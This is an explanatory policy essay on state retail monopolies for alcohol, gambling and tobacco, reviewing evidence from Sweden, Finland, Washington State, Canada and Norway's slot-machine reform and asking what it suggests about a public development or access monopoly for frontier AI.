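# What state retail monopolies on alcohol, gambling and tobacco suggest about public monopoly control of frontier AI

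## What is a state retail monopoly, and how could one reduce harm?

A state retail monopoly is a public body with the sole legal right to sell a good to consumers, whoever produces it. Governments have set up such bodies for alcohol, tobacco, gambling and opium, sometimes to limit harm and sometimes to raise money. In Sweden, for example, only Systembolaget may run shops selling drinks stronger than 3.5% alcohol. It had 452 shops in 2023 and accounted for about 83% of the country's registered alcohol sales in 2022, according to WHO's *Nordic alcohol monopolies* (2025).

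Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, comes from a small number of mostly private companies. Some people want one public body or international consortium to develop these models or control who can use them. They worry that companies racing each other will cut corners on safety, and that a company that pulls far ahead will hold power nobody voted for. Advocates of the liquor monopolies made a related complaint that publicans' pursuit of profit was part of the harm. Someone can copy an AI model in minutes, and models differ from liquor in many other ways. Nobody seems to have checked in any detail how far the comparison holds.

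### Monopolies and the alternatives to them

A monopoly can cover production, wholesale or retail. A production monopoly has the sole right to make a good. The biggest today is in China, where a state company makes nearly all the cigarettes, and WHO puts the Chinese market at a third of world cigarette sales. A wholesale monopoly has the sole right to supply shops and restaurants, as public liquor agencies do in most Canadian provinces. Retail monopolies on alcohol may sell it by the glass or by the bottle, but the Nordic ones sell only by the bottle, for drinking elsewhere.

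Governments that do not want a monopoly can choose between licensing and prohibition. Under licensing, several private sellers can trade if they have permits and follow rules. An English pub or corner shop, for instance, needs a licence from the local council to sell beer. Prohibition bans the trade, as Kuwait does with alcohol. Licensing is the usual alternative to monopoly, as the sociologist Robin Room explains in *Government alcohol monopolies as instruments for public health and welfare*, an essay for EHYT, a Finnish association that works to prevent substance abuse. Many countries combine licensing with monopoly. In Finland, grocers sell most drinks up to 8% alcohol and the state chain Alko has the exclusive right to retail anything stronger, which leaves Alko with only 39% of recorded consumption.

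### The Gothenburg system

In 1853 Sweden had more than 33,000 distilleries, many of them on farms, and its legislators thought drunkenness was out of control. Two ordinances of 1855 changed the trade, according to *In Sweden we have a System* (Rask, 2025), a legal history of the Swedish monopoly. One pushed distilling into factories, and by 1861 only 590 distilleries remained. The other required a licence to sell spirits at retail. Towns normally auctioned these licences for three years at most, so a publican who had bid high had good reason to sell as much as possible before the licence expired.

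The ordinance also let a town skip the auction and give its licences to a company formed for the purpose. Falun already had such a company from 1850 and Jönköping from 1852, but other towns copied Gothenburg's, founded in 1865. It was meant to run the city's bars for the moral and economic good of the working class, without regard to its own profit.

Reformers came to use the term "disinterested management" for the principle that nobody who runs the sale of a harmful good should profit from selling more of it. In Gothenburg it applied to both owners and staff. Shareholders received ordinary interest on their capital, which the law capped at 5% a year from 1895. *The Temperance Movement* (Blomquist and von Koch, 1904) points out that a company on those terms had no financial reason to grow. Companies commonly left some of their licences unused. *The Gothenberg system* reports that bar managers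 drew a fixed salary, plus a bonus only on sales of food and non-alcoholic drinks. Gothenburg also stopped serving spirits at six in winter and seven in summer, though national law allowed service until ten, and it refused buyers under 18 when the legal limit was 15.

The surplus went to the town, the county council and the regional agricultural society. In Gothenburg, it paid for workers' housing and libraries, among other things. From 1873 the law required every company to give up whatever remained after reasonable costs and to have its accounts audited. By 1914, one per cent of the revenue went to promoting temperance and dealing with the results of drunkenness (Thulin, *Temperance Question*). So publicans and shareholders no longer gained from extra sales, but the town council now did.

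The companies were not the only sellers either. They often passed licences on to private sellers for a fee. The companies mostly sold brännvin, the plain spirit that poorer Swedes drank, while wine merchants served the better off. Rask reports that Stockholm in 1911 had 26 company shops, 49 wine merchants and 1,886 grocers who sold wine, mainly fruit and berry wine.

Sweden created its national alcohol monopoly largely because prohibition was so popular. In the winter of 1909–10 about 56% of Swedish adults signed a petition for a total ban. Ivan Bratt, a physician who doubted that a ban could work, proposed instead to remove private profit from the trade and to supervise each buyer. In 1914 his Stockholm company began recording each buyer's purchases in a personal ration book. The company and its wholesale subsidiary then bought out the private wine merchants, and from 1919 the law barred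 those merchants from selling to the public. In 1923 the subsidiary obtained a legal monopoly on imports, wholesale and the refining of spirits. The ration book lasted until 1955. When Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, it had to give up four of its five alcohol monopolies but kept the retail one on the ground that it protects health.

Finland, Iceland and Norway also set up state monopolies, which replaced prohibition. WHO blames the three countries' bans for smuggling, illegal production and social unrest.

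### How a monopoly could lower harm

The most direct way a monopoly can reduce harm is by limiting availability. Competing shops open more branches and stay open later to win customers from each other. A monopoly has no competitors, so it can run a few shops and close them early without losing customers to a rival. Systembolaget, Sweden's alcohol monopoly, closes at three on Saturdays and does not open on Sundays. Buying a bottle then takes some planning, which presumably matters most for people who buy on impulse or are already drunk.

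A monopoly can also apply one price scheme in all its shops, keep every product above a minimum price and refuse to discount. Some of the leading studies of minimum prices come from Canadian provinces whose liquor monopolies adopted them early. The high Nordic taxes don't depend on a monopoly, since governments collect them through the tax authorities and could do the same with private shops. A monopoly can drop special offers and in-store advertising too. Retailers can be a large source of promotion, and in Australia they account for nearly half of the alcohol advertising in traditional media, according to figures in WHO's report.

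Age checks depend on the person at the till. In a private shop, a clerk who turns away a teenager or a drunk loses the employer a sale. Room argues that monopoly staff, who tend to have steady and decently paid jobs, are more likely to follow the rules, and their managers' pay does not depend on volume. Removing the profit motive matters more for alcohol than it would for most groceries, because the heaviest 15% of drinkers typically consume more than half of the total, so a seller who profits from volume depends largely on them. In the EHYT essay, Room adds that a monopoly also has a political effect, because it replaces private retailers who would otherwise lobby for longer hours and looser limits.

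Governments can do much of this without a monopoly. A licensing law can cap the number of shops, fix their hours, ban discounts and fine those who sell to children. But it cannot easily remove licensees' reason to test those limits or campaign against them, so the case for a single public seller rests mostly on incentives and ease of supervision. The two accounts above are not fully independent, since Room is one of the WHO report's five authors. They explain why a monopoly might lower harm, but how much drinking changed when governments opened or closed monopolies is an empirical question.

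### The argument that one seller sells less

Economists have a different argument for monopoly in harmful goods, which doesn't assume that the monopolist is public-spirited. The classic statement is *Defense of Organized Crime* (Buchanan 1972). A monopolist restricts output to keep the price up, and if the good is harmful, less of it may be an improvement, though people usually count restricted output against monopolies. Buchanan also argued that the police can watch a criminal trade at lower cost when a few groups control it.

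To see how the restriction works, suppose buyers will take a quantity Q at a price of P = 100 − Q. Each unit costs 20 to make and causes harm valued at 30 to people other than the buyer and seller.

Competing sellers undercut one another until the price falls to their cost of 20, and buyers take 80 units. That is too many, because the last units are worth little more than 20 to their buyers but cost society 50. The best quantity is 50 units, at which the last buyer values the good at exactly 50.

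If a single profit-maximising seller controls the market, its revenue is (100 − Q) × Q, so each further unit adds about 100 − 2Q. It stops expanding when this extra revenue falls to the unit cost of 20, at 40 units and a price of 60. To sell a 41st unit, it would have to lower the price from 60 to 59 for everybody. It would take in 59 on the new unit but lose 1 on each of the other 40, so its revenue would rise by only 19, less than the unit's cost of 20. A small competitor would bear little of the loss on the other 40 units, because other firms sell most of them.

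| Arrangement | Price | Units sold | Harm to others | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing sellers | 20 | 80 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Three rival sellers | 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| One profit-maximising monopolist | 60 | 40 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Many competing sellers, with a tax of 30 per unit | 50 | 50 | 1,500 | 1,250 |

Net benefit here is what the good is worth to its buyers, minus production cost and harm. The row for three rivals uses the standard Cournot model, in which each firm chooses its output taking the others' as given. Monopoly produces a much larger net benefit than open competition, but three rivals do exactly as well as the monopolist, because the monopolist sells ten units too few and the rivals sell ten too many. A tax of 30 produces a larger net benefit than any of these and doesn't require a monopoly.

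The result also depends on how much harm each unit does. With these demand and cost figures, monopoly is better than open competition only if the harm per unit is more than 20. If the harm is 10, the best quantity is 70, and the monopolist's 40 is far too low. If the harm is more than 40, even the monopolist sells too much.

Evidence from real criminal markets is suggestive at best. In *Gangs and Crime Deterrence*, Mansour, Marceau and Mongrain (2022) built a model, also with a straight-line demand curve, in which tougher policing can break a cartel into competing gangs and so raise total output. They cite Colombia, where between 80 and 250 organisations took over the cocaine trade after the authorities broke up the Medellín and Cali cartels, and production eventually rose. In the United States, the price of a gram of cocaine fell from about $500 in 1980 to $100 in 1996 while enforcement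 grew. But Mansour and colleagues concede that no evidence can confirm how far the cartels controlled prices, and other economists attribute the fall in price to cheaper production and distribution.

Sisk (1982) added bribery to the argument in *Police Corruption and Criminal Monopoly*. Corrupt police in effect sell criminals the right to operate in a district. An enforcer who earns money from a trade has a financial interest in its size, and a state that owns liquor shops has a similar interest.

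Even when everyone is honest, a monopolist that restricts sales at a given level of demand has a stronger motive than competing sellers to increase demand. Suppose an advertising campaign moves the demand curve up to P = 110 − Q. The monopolist now sells 45 units at 65, its profit rises from 1,600 to 2,025, and harm to others rises by 150. It would pay up to 425 for that campaign. If three rivals shared the market instead, each would gain only about 106, because the others would share the benefit. Under open competition, the price would return to cost and no seller would gain. A campaign costing 300 would therefore be worth buying for the monopolist, but not for any of the three rivals acting alone.

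Buchanan's argument and the Gothenburg one thus rely on opposite motives. Buchanan's monopolist sells less because it seeks profit, while a Gothenburg manager was supposed to push spirits less because he gained nothing from selling them. In this example, a public monopoly that gives up profit and charges cost plus the tax will sell the same 50 units as licensed shops would. Any further reduction in harm has to come from limiting hours, outlets and promotion, and from checking ages.

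### Exclusivity, ownership, mandate and scope

The word "monopoly" covers arrangements that can differ in four ways, and a finding about one feature may not apply to another.

Exclusivity means that only one body may sell or make the good. In the example, output is lower entirely because of exclusivity, so a private monopoly would reduce it as much as a public one.

Ownership concerns who holds the company and receives its surplus. The Gothenburg companies had private shareholders whose returns were capped. The Finnish state owns Alko, but Alko competes with grocers to sell weaker drinks.

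A monopoly's mandate is the goal that law or its owner sets for it. The *kabaks*, state-controlled taverns in tsarist Russia, existed largely to raise revenue. The Nordic monopolies also combine state control with exclusive rights, but their mandate is now to limit harm. Room warns that a monopoly under a finance department is less likely to serve public health. That may be right as a tendency, but WHO lists Systembolaget, often the model case, under Sweden's Ministry of Finance, so the choice of ministry alone does not determine whether a monopoly serves public health.

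A monopoly's scope is the stage of the trade it covers. For AI, the two main options are a development monopoly, where only one body may train frontier models, and an access monopoly, where only one body may offer them to users, whoever trained them. A development monopoly corresponds roughly to a production monopoly, while an access monopoly is closer to a liquor shop. The Nordic retail monopolies are therefore much more direct evidence about access than about development. Systembolaget does not decide how many breweries there are or how hard they compete, and an access monopoly would not by itself stop companies from racing each other to train new models.

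## Did alcohol monopolies reduce drinking and its harms?

Most of the evidence comes from places that privatised, meaning they opened a monopoly's sales to private sellers. People usually bought more of the privatised drink afterwards, sometimes far more. Total drinking rose by less. Researchers have measured injuries, deaths and crime much less often than sales. It is also hard to separate the monopoly's own effect on drinking from the effects of the scarce shops, short hours and high prices that came with it.

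### The Community Guide review

The most cited review is *Effects of Alcohol Retail Privatization on Excessive Alcohol Consumption and Related Harms* (Hahn, Middleton and colleagues, 2012). It belongs to the Community Guide, a series of evidence reviews run from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The review covers 17 studies of 12 privatisations between 1950 and 2000. Eight were in US states, three in Canadian provinces and one in Finland.

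Sales of the privatised drink rose by a median of 44.4% per head. The middle half of the results ranged from 4.5% to 122.5%, so the median is a poor guide to any single case. Sales of other drinks fell by a median of 2.2%, so few buyers were simply switching from them.

When sales of the privatised drink rise by 44.4% and sales of other drinks fall by 2.2%, total alcohol sales rise by much less than 44.4%. If the privatised drink makes up a quarter of all alcohol sold, total sales rise by 0.25 × 44.4% − 0.75 × 2.2%, or about 9.5%. If it makes up a tenth, they rise by about 2.5%. The result also varies widely across the spread of estimates for the privatised drink. With a quarter share and the same 2.2% fall in other drinks, a 4.5% rise in the privatised drink leaves total sales slightly lower, while a 122.5% rise increases them by 29%.

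Hahn and colleagues use alcohol sales per head as a stand-in for excessive drinking. They rely on a theory that the share of heavy drinkers in a population grows with the square of its average consumption, so a 9.5% rise in total sales would mean about 20% more heavy drinkers (1.095 squared is 1.20). But this rule comes from comparing different populations, and it could mislead if a reform mainly leads light drinkers to buy a little more.

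The reviewers rated all 17 studies as only fair in quality, which in their scheme means two to four threats to validity. Estimates can also depend heavily on method, as they did in Iowa, which privatised wine in 1985 and spirits in 1987. Of two research teams that studied the state's sales figures, one found that wine sales rose by 93%, and the other found a lasting rise of 0.5% that it could not distinguish from zero. For spirits, their estimates were 9.5% and 0.7%. The teams covered different years, used different models and disagreed about whether to count wine coolers as wine.

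Only two of the privatisation studies looked at harm, and neither found an increase. Traffic deaths in Alberta were 11.3% lower, with a confidence interval from 33.9% lower to 19.0% higher. In Iowa, night-time crashes fell by 1.6% and liver cirrhosis by 5.5%, but the study had no comparison state and its "before" figures for deaths included part of the first year of private wine sales. The "strong evidence" that Hahn and colleagues find against privatisation is therefore about consumption. On that basis, the Community Preventive Services Task Force's *Alcohol Excessive Consumption* recommends against further privatisation in the US.

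Later assessments have been more critical of this literature. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a 2025 review of reviews, reports that an earlier overview rated two reviews of privatisation as low quality, and it judges that overview itself to be at high risk of bias. These ratings concern how carefully the reviewers selected and checked their studies. They give more reason to doubt the exact size of the effect than its direction.

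### Beer in Finland and Sweden

Finland's Alcohol Act of 1969 let grocers and cafés sell medium-strength beer, up to 4.7% alcohol. According to WHO, total alcohol consumption rose by 46% and consumption of medium-strength beer by 242%, while consumption of light beer fell by half. No other nationwide privatisation has been followed by such a large increase, but the Act also lifted a ban on rural shops run by Alko, the state monopoly. The number of Alko shops grew by 22% and the number of fully licensed restaurants by 46%, so the monopoly was expanding at the same time as its competitors.

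One Finnish study helps to separate the effects of these changes because it interviewed the same people before the Act and again the following year. Hahn and colleagues report that respondents drank on average 1.7 litres more pure alcohol a year, and that medium-strength beer accounted for 86% of the increase. This suggests that the beer contributed more than the new Alko shops did, though new restaurants could sell the beer too. Accounts differ on whose drinking increased most. WHO reports that it was people who already drank a lot, whereas Hahn and colleagues report that it was people who had drunk between half a litre and two litres of pure alcohol a year, which is at most two or three drinks a week.

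Swedish groceries began selling medium-strength beer in 1965, and over the next twelve years total alcohol sales were 15% higher than in 1961–65. In 1977 the state monopoly took back sales of this beer from private shops. Total alcohol sales over the following three years were 15% lower than in 1965–77, or about 2% below their 1961–65 level. A general trend towards more drinking could explain the rise but not the fall.

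Remonopolisation cut the number of outlets for this beer from 11,550 to 300. The one study of the effects on harm compared the four years before with the four years after. Hospital admissions for alcoholism, intoxication and alcoholic psychosis fell in every age group, and by 20% among people aged 10 to 19. Motor vehicle crashes fell by 14% in three of the four age groups and by 4.4% among those aged 20 to 39. Suicides and falls also declined. But assaults rose by 7% to 15% in three of the four age groups, and many of the changes the study found were not statistically significant.

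This is still the best evidence that taking sales back can reduce harm. It is weaker evidence that only a monopoly could have done it, because Sweden had regulated the private sellers badly. The minimum age for buying the beer was 16, most grocers did not enforce it, and brewers advertised heavily. Schools and youth clubs reported binge drinking among children as young as ten. A higher age limit with real penalties might have prevented some of this while leaving the beer in groceries.

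### A model of Sweden without Systembolaget

Sweden has never abolished its alcohol monopoly, Systembolaget, so *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly* (Stockwell, Sherk and colleagues, 2018) models what would happen if it did. It considers two scenarios, one in which private liquor shops replace Systembolaget and one in which all 6,900 of the country's grocery shops sell alcohol.

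The researchers first estimated how much each replacement would change the number of outlets, opening hours, prices and promotion, using Swedish expert opinion and experience in Canada and the United States. They then took the effect of each change on consumption from published studies and added the effects together. Finally, they converted the extra drinking into deaths, hospital stays and crimes.

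| Change | Private liquor shops | Effect on recorded drinking | Grocery shops | Effect on recorded drinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outlets | 3 times as many | +9.5% | 16 times as many | +16.4% |
| Sunday opening | 12 hours | +1.0% | 14 hours | +1.2% |
| Hours, Monday to Saturday | 44% longer | +3.8% | 68% longer | +4.8% |
| Average prices | 1.4–6.0% higher | −2.8% | 0.7–3.0% higher | −1.4% |
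| Cheapest prices | 12.5–20.6% lower | +13.3% | 15.6–25.7% lower | +16.7% |
| Promotion | Half the reverse of an advertising ban | +2.5% | The full reverse of a ban | +5.0% |

These effects add up to about 27% for liquor shops and 43% for groceries. Total drinking rises by less, 20.0% and 31.2%, because it includes alcohol that Swedes bring in from abroad or make at home, which is assumed to fall slightly.

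For the last step, Stockwell and colleagues used two methods. The first uses international research on how the risk of each disease or injury rises with drinking. It predicts 763 more deaths and 10,859 more hospital stays a year with liquor shops, and 1,234 more deaths and 16,118 more hospital stays with groceries. The second uses how Swedish death and crime rates moved with consumption between 1987 and 2015. With liquor shops, it predicts 850 more deaths from cirrhosis, injury and suicide, 17,407 more assaults and 4,669 more drink-driving offences. With groceries, it predicts 1,418 more deaths from those causes, 28,680 more assaults and 7,940 more drink-driving offences.

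The first method's results are often quoted as increases of 47% and 76% in alcohol-related deaths. These percentages are large partly because they are measured from a small net baseline. The researchers followed the usual assumption that light drinking protects against some heart disease and diabetes, and they subtracted the deaths it supposedly prevents. Many of the extra deaths in the model therefore come from losing that protection, which many researchers now doubt exists. For conditions where alcohol only does harm, the model's deaths rise by 22% and 35%.

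The model has other weaknesses. Nearly half of the net effect in the liquor-shop scenario comes from lower prices for the cheapest drinks, and the estimates of how drinkers respond to those prices come only from the Canadian province of Saskatchewan. The model also adds the effects together, which assumes that a drinker who buys more because a shop is closer will buy still more because it is open later. Studies from several countries suggest that the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, although an earlier Swedish analysis favoured multiplying them. The published ranges for consumption do not include the uncertainty from these choices.

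Systembolaget paid for the study, which is the best-known forecast of what would happen if its monopoly were abolished. Its agreement with the researchers kept its staff out of project meetings and let them comment only on matters of fact. That is a reasonable safeguard, though Systembolaget still had a stake in the findings.

### Washington State

In June 2012 the US state of Washington let private shops sell spirits, after 58% of voters backed the change. Private shops already sold beer and wine. The number of outlets for spirits rose from about 330 to over 1,400, with most of the new ones in and around cities. The state also imposed new fees on sellers, and prices went up.

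Studies disagree about whether drinking rose after the 2012 privatization. Illanes and Moshary (2019), in a preliminary draft of *Deregulation through Direct Democracy*, used quarterly sales to estimate that spirits purchases rose by about 13%, after allowing for the seasons and an existing upward trend. They found no matching drop in beer. Among households that recorded their shopping, the share buying spirits in a given month doubled, from 7.6% to 15.1%. But *Survey Estimates of Changes in Alcohol Use Patterns Following the 2012 Privatization* (Kerr, Williams and colleagues, 2018), which asked people how much they drank, found no change in total alcohol and a decline in spirits. The Alcohol Research Group, a Californian institute, also found little change in spirits use per head.

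The gap may be narrower than it looks. If spirits supply a third of the alcohol people drink, a 13% rise in spirits adds only about 4% to the total, which a survey could easily miss. Washington also legalised cannabis in 2012 and cut its beer tax in 2013, so later figures reflect those changes as well as privatisation.

The results for harm are also mixed. Illanes and Moshary found no rise in alcohol-related car accidents. Detected sales of alcohol to minors rose after the reform and levelled off within a year, perhaps because new sellers were learning the rules or inspectors were watching them more closely. Public health researchers told a local broadcaster that alcohol-related emergency visits around Seattle had increased and that teenagers had become more accepting of drinking (Banse 2014, *Researchers Say Liquor Privatization Has Reshaped Youth Alcohol Perceptions*).

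The most careful study of harm is *Washington's Liquor License System and Alcohol-Related Adverse Health Outcomes* (Phillips, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021). It compared counties in Washington with counties in neighbouring Oregon, which kept its monopoly, over two and a half years on either side of the reform. Hospital stays for alcohol-related disorders did not rise faster in Washington than in Oregon. Stays for accidental injuries rose faster in Washington's urban counties, by 0.289 per 1,000 residents per quarter, but not significantly faster in its rural counties or in the state as a whole.

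The increase appeared where most of the new shops were, as one would expect, and it held up when the researchers used other comparison states. Its size is harder to believe. Before the reform, the average Washington county had 1.65 hospital stays for accidental injuries per 1,000 residents per quarter, and falls were the most common cause. A modest rise in spirits sales would have to explain an increase equal to about a sixth of all accidental injuries that led to a hospital stay. A narrower count of injuries where doctors had recorded intoxication rose by about 23% in the same urban counties, which is easier to believe.

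### Canada, and Finland again

Alberta privatised fully, and its liquor outlets increased from 310 to 983 within ten years, according to *Alcohol beverage control, privatization and the geographic distribution of alcohol outlets*. British Columbia kept its government shops but allowed many more private ones, so researchers can compare districts under the same taxes and advertising rules. Alcohol-related deaths there rose by 3.25% for each 20% increase in the density of private shops. *Closing the Gap Between Evidence and Action*, a 2026 paper on Canadian alcohol policy, cites further work linking British Columbia's new shops to more hospital admissions and drink-driving offences. It also reports that suicides increased as Alberta privatised in stages between 1985 and 1994.

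These local comparisons partly fill the gap on harm in the Community Guide review. But private retailers choose where to open, and if they pick districts where drinking is already rising, their shops will seem to cause harm that would have happened without them.

Recorded alcohol sales jumped in Iqaluit, the capital of the Canadian territory of Nunavut, without any privatisation. A beer and wine store opened there in 2017, after 77% of voters supported it. Officials hoped it would draw people away from spirits, and spirits sales fell by 12.8%, but beer sales grew by 73% and wine by 350%. *Do individual liquor permit systems help Indigenous communities to manage alcohol?* found that total sales, measured as pure alcohol, rose by 73.8%. Some of the increase may have replaced unrecorded illegal sales. Still, the case suggests that easier access can raise sales even when a monopoly stays in place.

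Finland has loosened its monopoly twice since 2018. Until that year, drinks between 4.7% and 5.5% alcohol were sold in about 350 Alko shops. By the end of it, 5,904 retailers had licences to sell them. In June 2024 Finland raised the limit for fermented drinks in grocery shops to 8%. WHO counts the new outlets but does not estimate either reform's effect on drinking. Its figures show no obvious jump in Finnish consumption, but they stop in 2019, before the second reform, and the first was a small change for shoppers who could already buy 4.7% beer in grocery shops.

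A 2023 model by Sherk and colleagues, summarised by WHO, predicts that full privatisation in Finland would raise alcohol use by 9.0%, and that a return to rules like Sweden's would lower it by 15.8%. The predicted rise is far smaller than those forecast for Sweden, as one would expect given that Finland's monopoly has already lost much of its trade.

### Comparing countries

Adults in the European Union drank an average of 11.0 litres of pure alcohol in 2019. WHO points out that people in all the Nordic countries with monopolies drank less, but people in Italy and Greece, which have no such monopoly, drank less than people in Sweden, Finland and Iceland. Denmark, the only Nordic country without a monopoly, ranked next to Sweden in consumption. Finland's burden of death and disability from alcohol was slightly above the EU average. WHO attributes this to looser rules on sales, but Finland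 also has a long tradition of binge drinking.

The contrast is sharper among teenagers. In a 2019 survey of Europeans aged 15 and 16, 40% of Danes had been drunk in the past month, compared with 9.4% of Swedes, 8.6% of Norwegians and 3.8% of Icelanders. But the European average was 13%, the same as in Finland, so Denmark is the outlier. Danish parents are also unusually relaxed about teenage drinking. Only 19% of Danes thought it wrong to occasionally give alcohol to someone under 18, compared with 69% of Swedes.

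Monopolies control age checks directly, and their record is strong. When young-looking test customers tried to buy alcohol in 2022, staff asked for identification 97% of the time at both Systembolaget and Alko, and 96% at Norway's Vinmonopolet. WHO compares these figures with compliance rates of 12% in Slovenia, 28% in the Netherlands and 55% in Lithuania. But countries differ in how strictly they enforce these laws, and Washington's experience suggests that private shops can improve quickly when they are inspected. A fairer test would send the same customers to public and private shops in the same town.

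WHO's report is more an informed case for the monopolies than an outside audit. Thirteen governments, including those of Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden, helped pay for it, as did the European Union. The research community is also small. Room and one of his co-authors on the report, Jürgen Rehm, had advised Hahn's team. So had Tim Stockwell and Harold Holder, who later co-wrote the Systembolaget model, and two of their co-authors on that model reviewed the WHO report. None of this makes the findings wrong, but agreement among these three documents is less reassuring than agreement among unconnected researchers would be.

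### Would licensed shops under the same limits do as well?

Privatisation has usually ended the state's monopoly, brought in private owners and multiplied the number of shops at the same time. Nobody seems to have studied a government that privatised while keeping the number of outlets, opening hours and prices the same. The Community Preventive Services Task Force lists the role of regulation among the open research questions. The same question arises for AI, since a government could restrict access to a model without selling it.

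All of the extra drinking that the Systembolaget model predicts comes from more shops, longer hours, lower prices for the cheapest drinks and more promotion. If licensing kept all four at today's levels, the model would predict slightly less drinking than now, because average prices would still rise. Stockwell and colleagues left out stricter age checks because they could not quantify them, so the model includes no benefit from public ownership as such.

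There is also direct evidence that higher taxes reduce alcohol sales. When Illinois raised its alcohol taxes in 2009, heavy-drinking households cut their purchases by 6.4% relative to other states, according to *The IARC Perspective on the Effects of Alcohol Policies*, a 2025 summary of work by the International Agency for Research on Cancer. A tax rise in Maryland in 2011 lowered sales per head by about 3.8%.

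Washington's experience can be used to estimate roughly how far higher prices offset the effect of more shops. Illanes and Moshary put the price increase at 11%. The Swedish estimates in Stockwell's model imply that a 1% rise in the price of spirits reduces purchases by 0.96%, so the price increase alone should have cut purchases by about a tenth. Purchases rose by 13% instead, which suggests that the new shops would have raised them by about a quarter had prices not changed. On the same assumptions, a further price rise of about 14% would have cancelled the 13% increase. Americans may not respond to prices as Swedes do, but a legislature could impose a tax that raised prices by that much.

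The literature review *Examining the Effectiveness and/or Cost-effectiveness of Policies for Reducing Alcohol Consumption* (Guindon, Fatima and colleagues, 2021) concludes that monopolies may limit drinking but warns that the form of privatisation varies between studies. It cites an older synthesis suggesting that licensing may bring similar benefits where a monopoly is not possible. Of the five reviews it found on outlet density, three linked more shops to more drinking and two had mixed results.

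Stockwell and colleagues accept that strict licensing could work in theory. But they object, as Room does, that private sellers lobby for looser rules, and they add that the industry goes to court. Scotland's parliament decided in 2012 to set a minimum price for alcohol, but legal challenges led by the industry delayed it for six years. A monopoly can change its prices with little delay, which is a real advantage, though Scotland did eventually get its minimum price. And Finland loosened its rules despite having a state monopoly, allowing grocery shops to sell stronger drinks in 1969, 2018 and 2024.

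## Did gambling and tobacco monopolies reduce harm?

Countries with gambling monopolies tend to have about as much problem gambling as countries with licensing, or slightly less. Few studies have tested whether the monopoly is the reason for any difference. The most informative case is Norway, where gambling problems fell after the government removed private slot machines and later introduced fewer, less intense ones run by the state. Changing the machines probably mattered more than changing who owned them. State tobacco companies existed mostly to make cigarettes and raise money, yet people generally smoked more after governments sold these companies or let in foreign competitors.

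### Comparing gambling regimes

For a 2021 systematic review, researchers looked for studies comparing gambling monopolies with licensing systems. They started with 4,342 records and ended with 21 publications, and they reached that number only by including papers that argued a case without new data.

Only six of the results concern how common problem gambling is. Three comparisons across countries found no difference attributable to the regime. A paper on the United Kingdom argued mainly that evidence was lacking. In Denmark, problem gambling was more common among people who played the licensed games than among those who played the monopoly's games, but this is probably due to the games themselves, since a weekly lottery is less habit-forming than an online casino, whoever runs it. The remaining result is from Norway, so the reviewers' finding that problem gambling is lower or similar under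 monopoly depends heavily on one country.

The eight results on total gambling are no stronger. Two of the three cross-country comparisons found little difference. The third found that monopoly casinos in France and the Netherlands expanded less aggressively than competing casinos in the United States, but its data are more than 20 years old. In Switzerland, the licensed casinos and the monopoly lottery both tried to expand their sales. Two papers, on Germany and Australia, argued that licensed companies push harder for growth. The reviewers concluded that consumption may be somewhat lower under monopoly, depending on how the operator does business.

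The reviewers also suggested that a country's level of harm may depend less on its regime than on how easily people can gamble, which games they can play, and how much is done on prevention and independent monitoring. This fits the alcohol evidence, where outlets, hours, prices and promotion accounted for all the extra drinking in the model of Sweden without its monopoly. But the reviewers reached this conclusion partly by elimination. Their most direct evidence is that European countries with higher public health spending tend to have less problem gambling, and those countries differ in many other ways. Governments may also choose a monopoly because gambling is already causing trouble, which would make monopolies look less effective than they are.

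### How Norway replaced its slot machines

Norway loosened its rules on slot machines in the 1990s. More operators entered the market, and new machines accepted banknotes as well as coins. By 2001 more than 100 private operators ran about 19,000 machines in grocery shops, shopping centres and bus stations. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) reports that slot machines brought in 45% of Norwegian gambling revenue, net of winnings, in 2005.

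Norway's government decided to give Norsk Tipping, the state gambling company, the sole right to run slot machines. The private operators sued, and the case went through all three levels of the Norwegian courts and the EFTA Court, which interprets European market law for Norway. From 1 July 2006, while the case was still under way, the government banned slot machines from taking banknotes, so players had to use coins. The Supreme Court ruled for the government, and the private machines disappeared at the end of June 2007.

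For the next year and a half Norway had no legal slot machines outside bingo halls. Norsk Tipping then introduced terminals called Multix, mostly from 2009. A central server connects them, and nobody can play without a personal card. This lets the company enforce a maximum loss on each player, and players can set a lower limit or exclude themselves. According to the Nordic Welfare Centre, the terminals also have less stimulating lights and sounds and do not pay out winnings in cash. Norsk Tipping installed about one terminal for every five of the earlier private machines.

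The table below shows the share of adults who scored 3 or more out of 27 on the Canadian Problem Gambling Index, a set of nine survey questions. This range includes both "moderate-risk" and "problem" gamblers. The surveys used different samples and methods, so small changes may not be real.

| Year | Moderate-risk or problem gamblers | Slot machines and online casino games legally on offer |
|---|---|---|
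| 2005 | 5.5% | Private machines that took banknotes |
| 2007 | 4.3% | Private machines that took only coins, until the end of June |
| 2008 | 3.6% | No slot machines outside bingo halls |
| 2010 | 4.4% | State terminals with a card and loss limit |
| 2013 | 3.0% | The same |
| 2015 | 3.2% | State terminals and a state online casino |
| 2019 | 4.5% | The same |
| 2022 | 2.9% | The same, with lower loss limits |

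Far fewer people played slot machines after the reform. In Engebø and colleagues' surveys, the share of Norwegians who had played them in the past year averaged 18.7% in 2005–07 and 1.5% in 2008–13. A few players moved elsewhere. The share who gambled on foreign websites rose from 3.6% to 4.2%, and the share who gambled in bingo halls from 1.7% to 2.3%.

The revenue figures suggest more substitution. Total gambling revenue fell from 11.7 billion kroner in 2005 to 7.9 billion in 2008. Slot machines brought in about 5.3 billion of the 2005 total, so revenue from other games rose by about 1.5 billion. That growth replaced at most a little over a quarter of what people had lost on the machines, and some of it would have happened anyway.

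Calls to the national gambling helpline fell even faster than spending, from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008, or by 69%. Hahn and colleagues applied a rule to alcohol in which heavy use grows with the square of average use. Under that rule, a 33% fall in revenue would cut heavy gambling by about 54%. But calls are an imperfect measure of harm because interest in the helpline may have faded after its launch, as Rossow (2014) warns in the conference slides *Gambling and gambling regulation in Norway*.

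Surveys that followed the same people also found improvement. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) surveyed 1,293 former slot-machine players twice in 2007, before and after the ban. They gambled less often and had fewer problems the second time. But some heavy gamblers would have cut back even without the ban, as people often do after an unusually bad spell.

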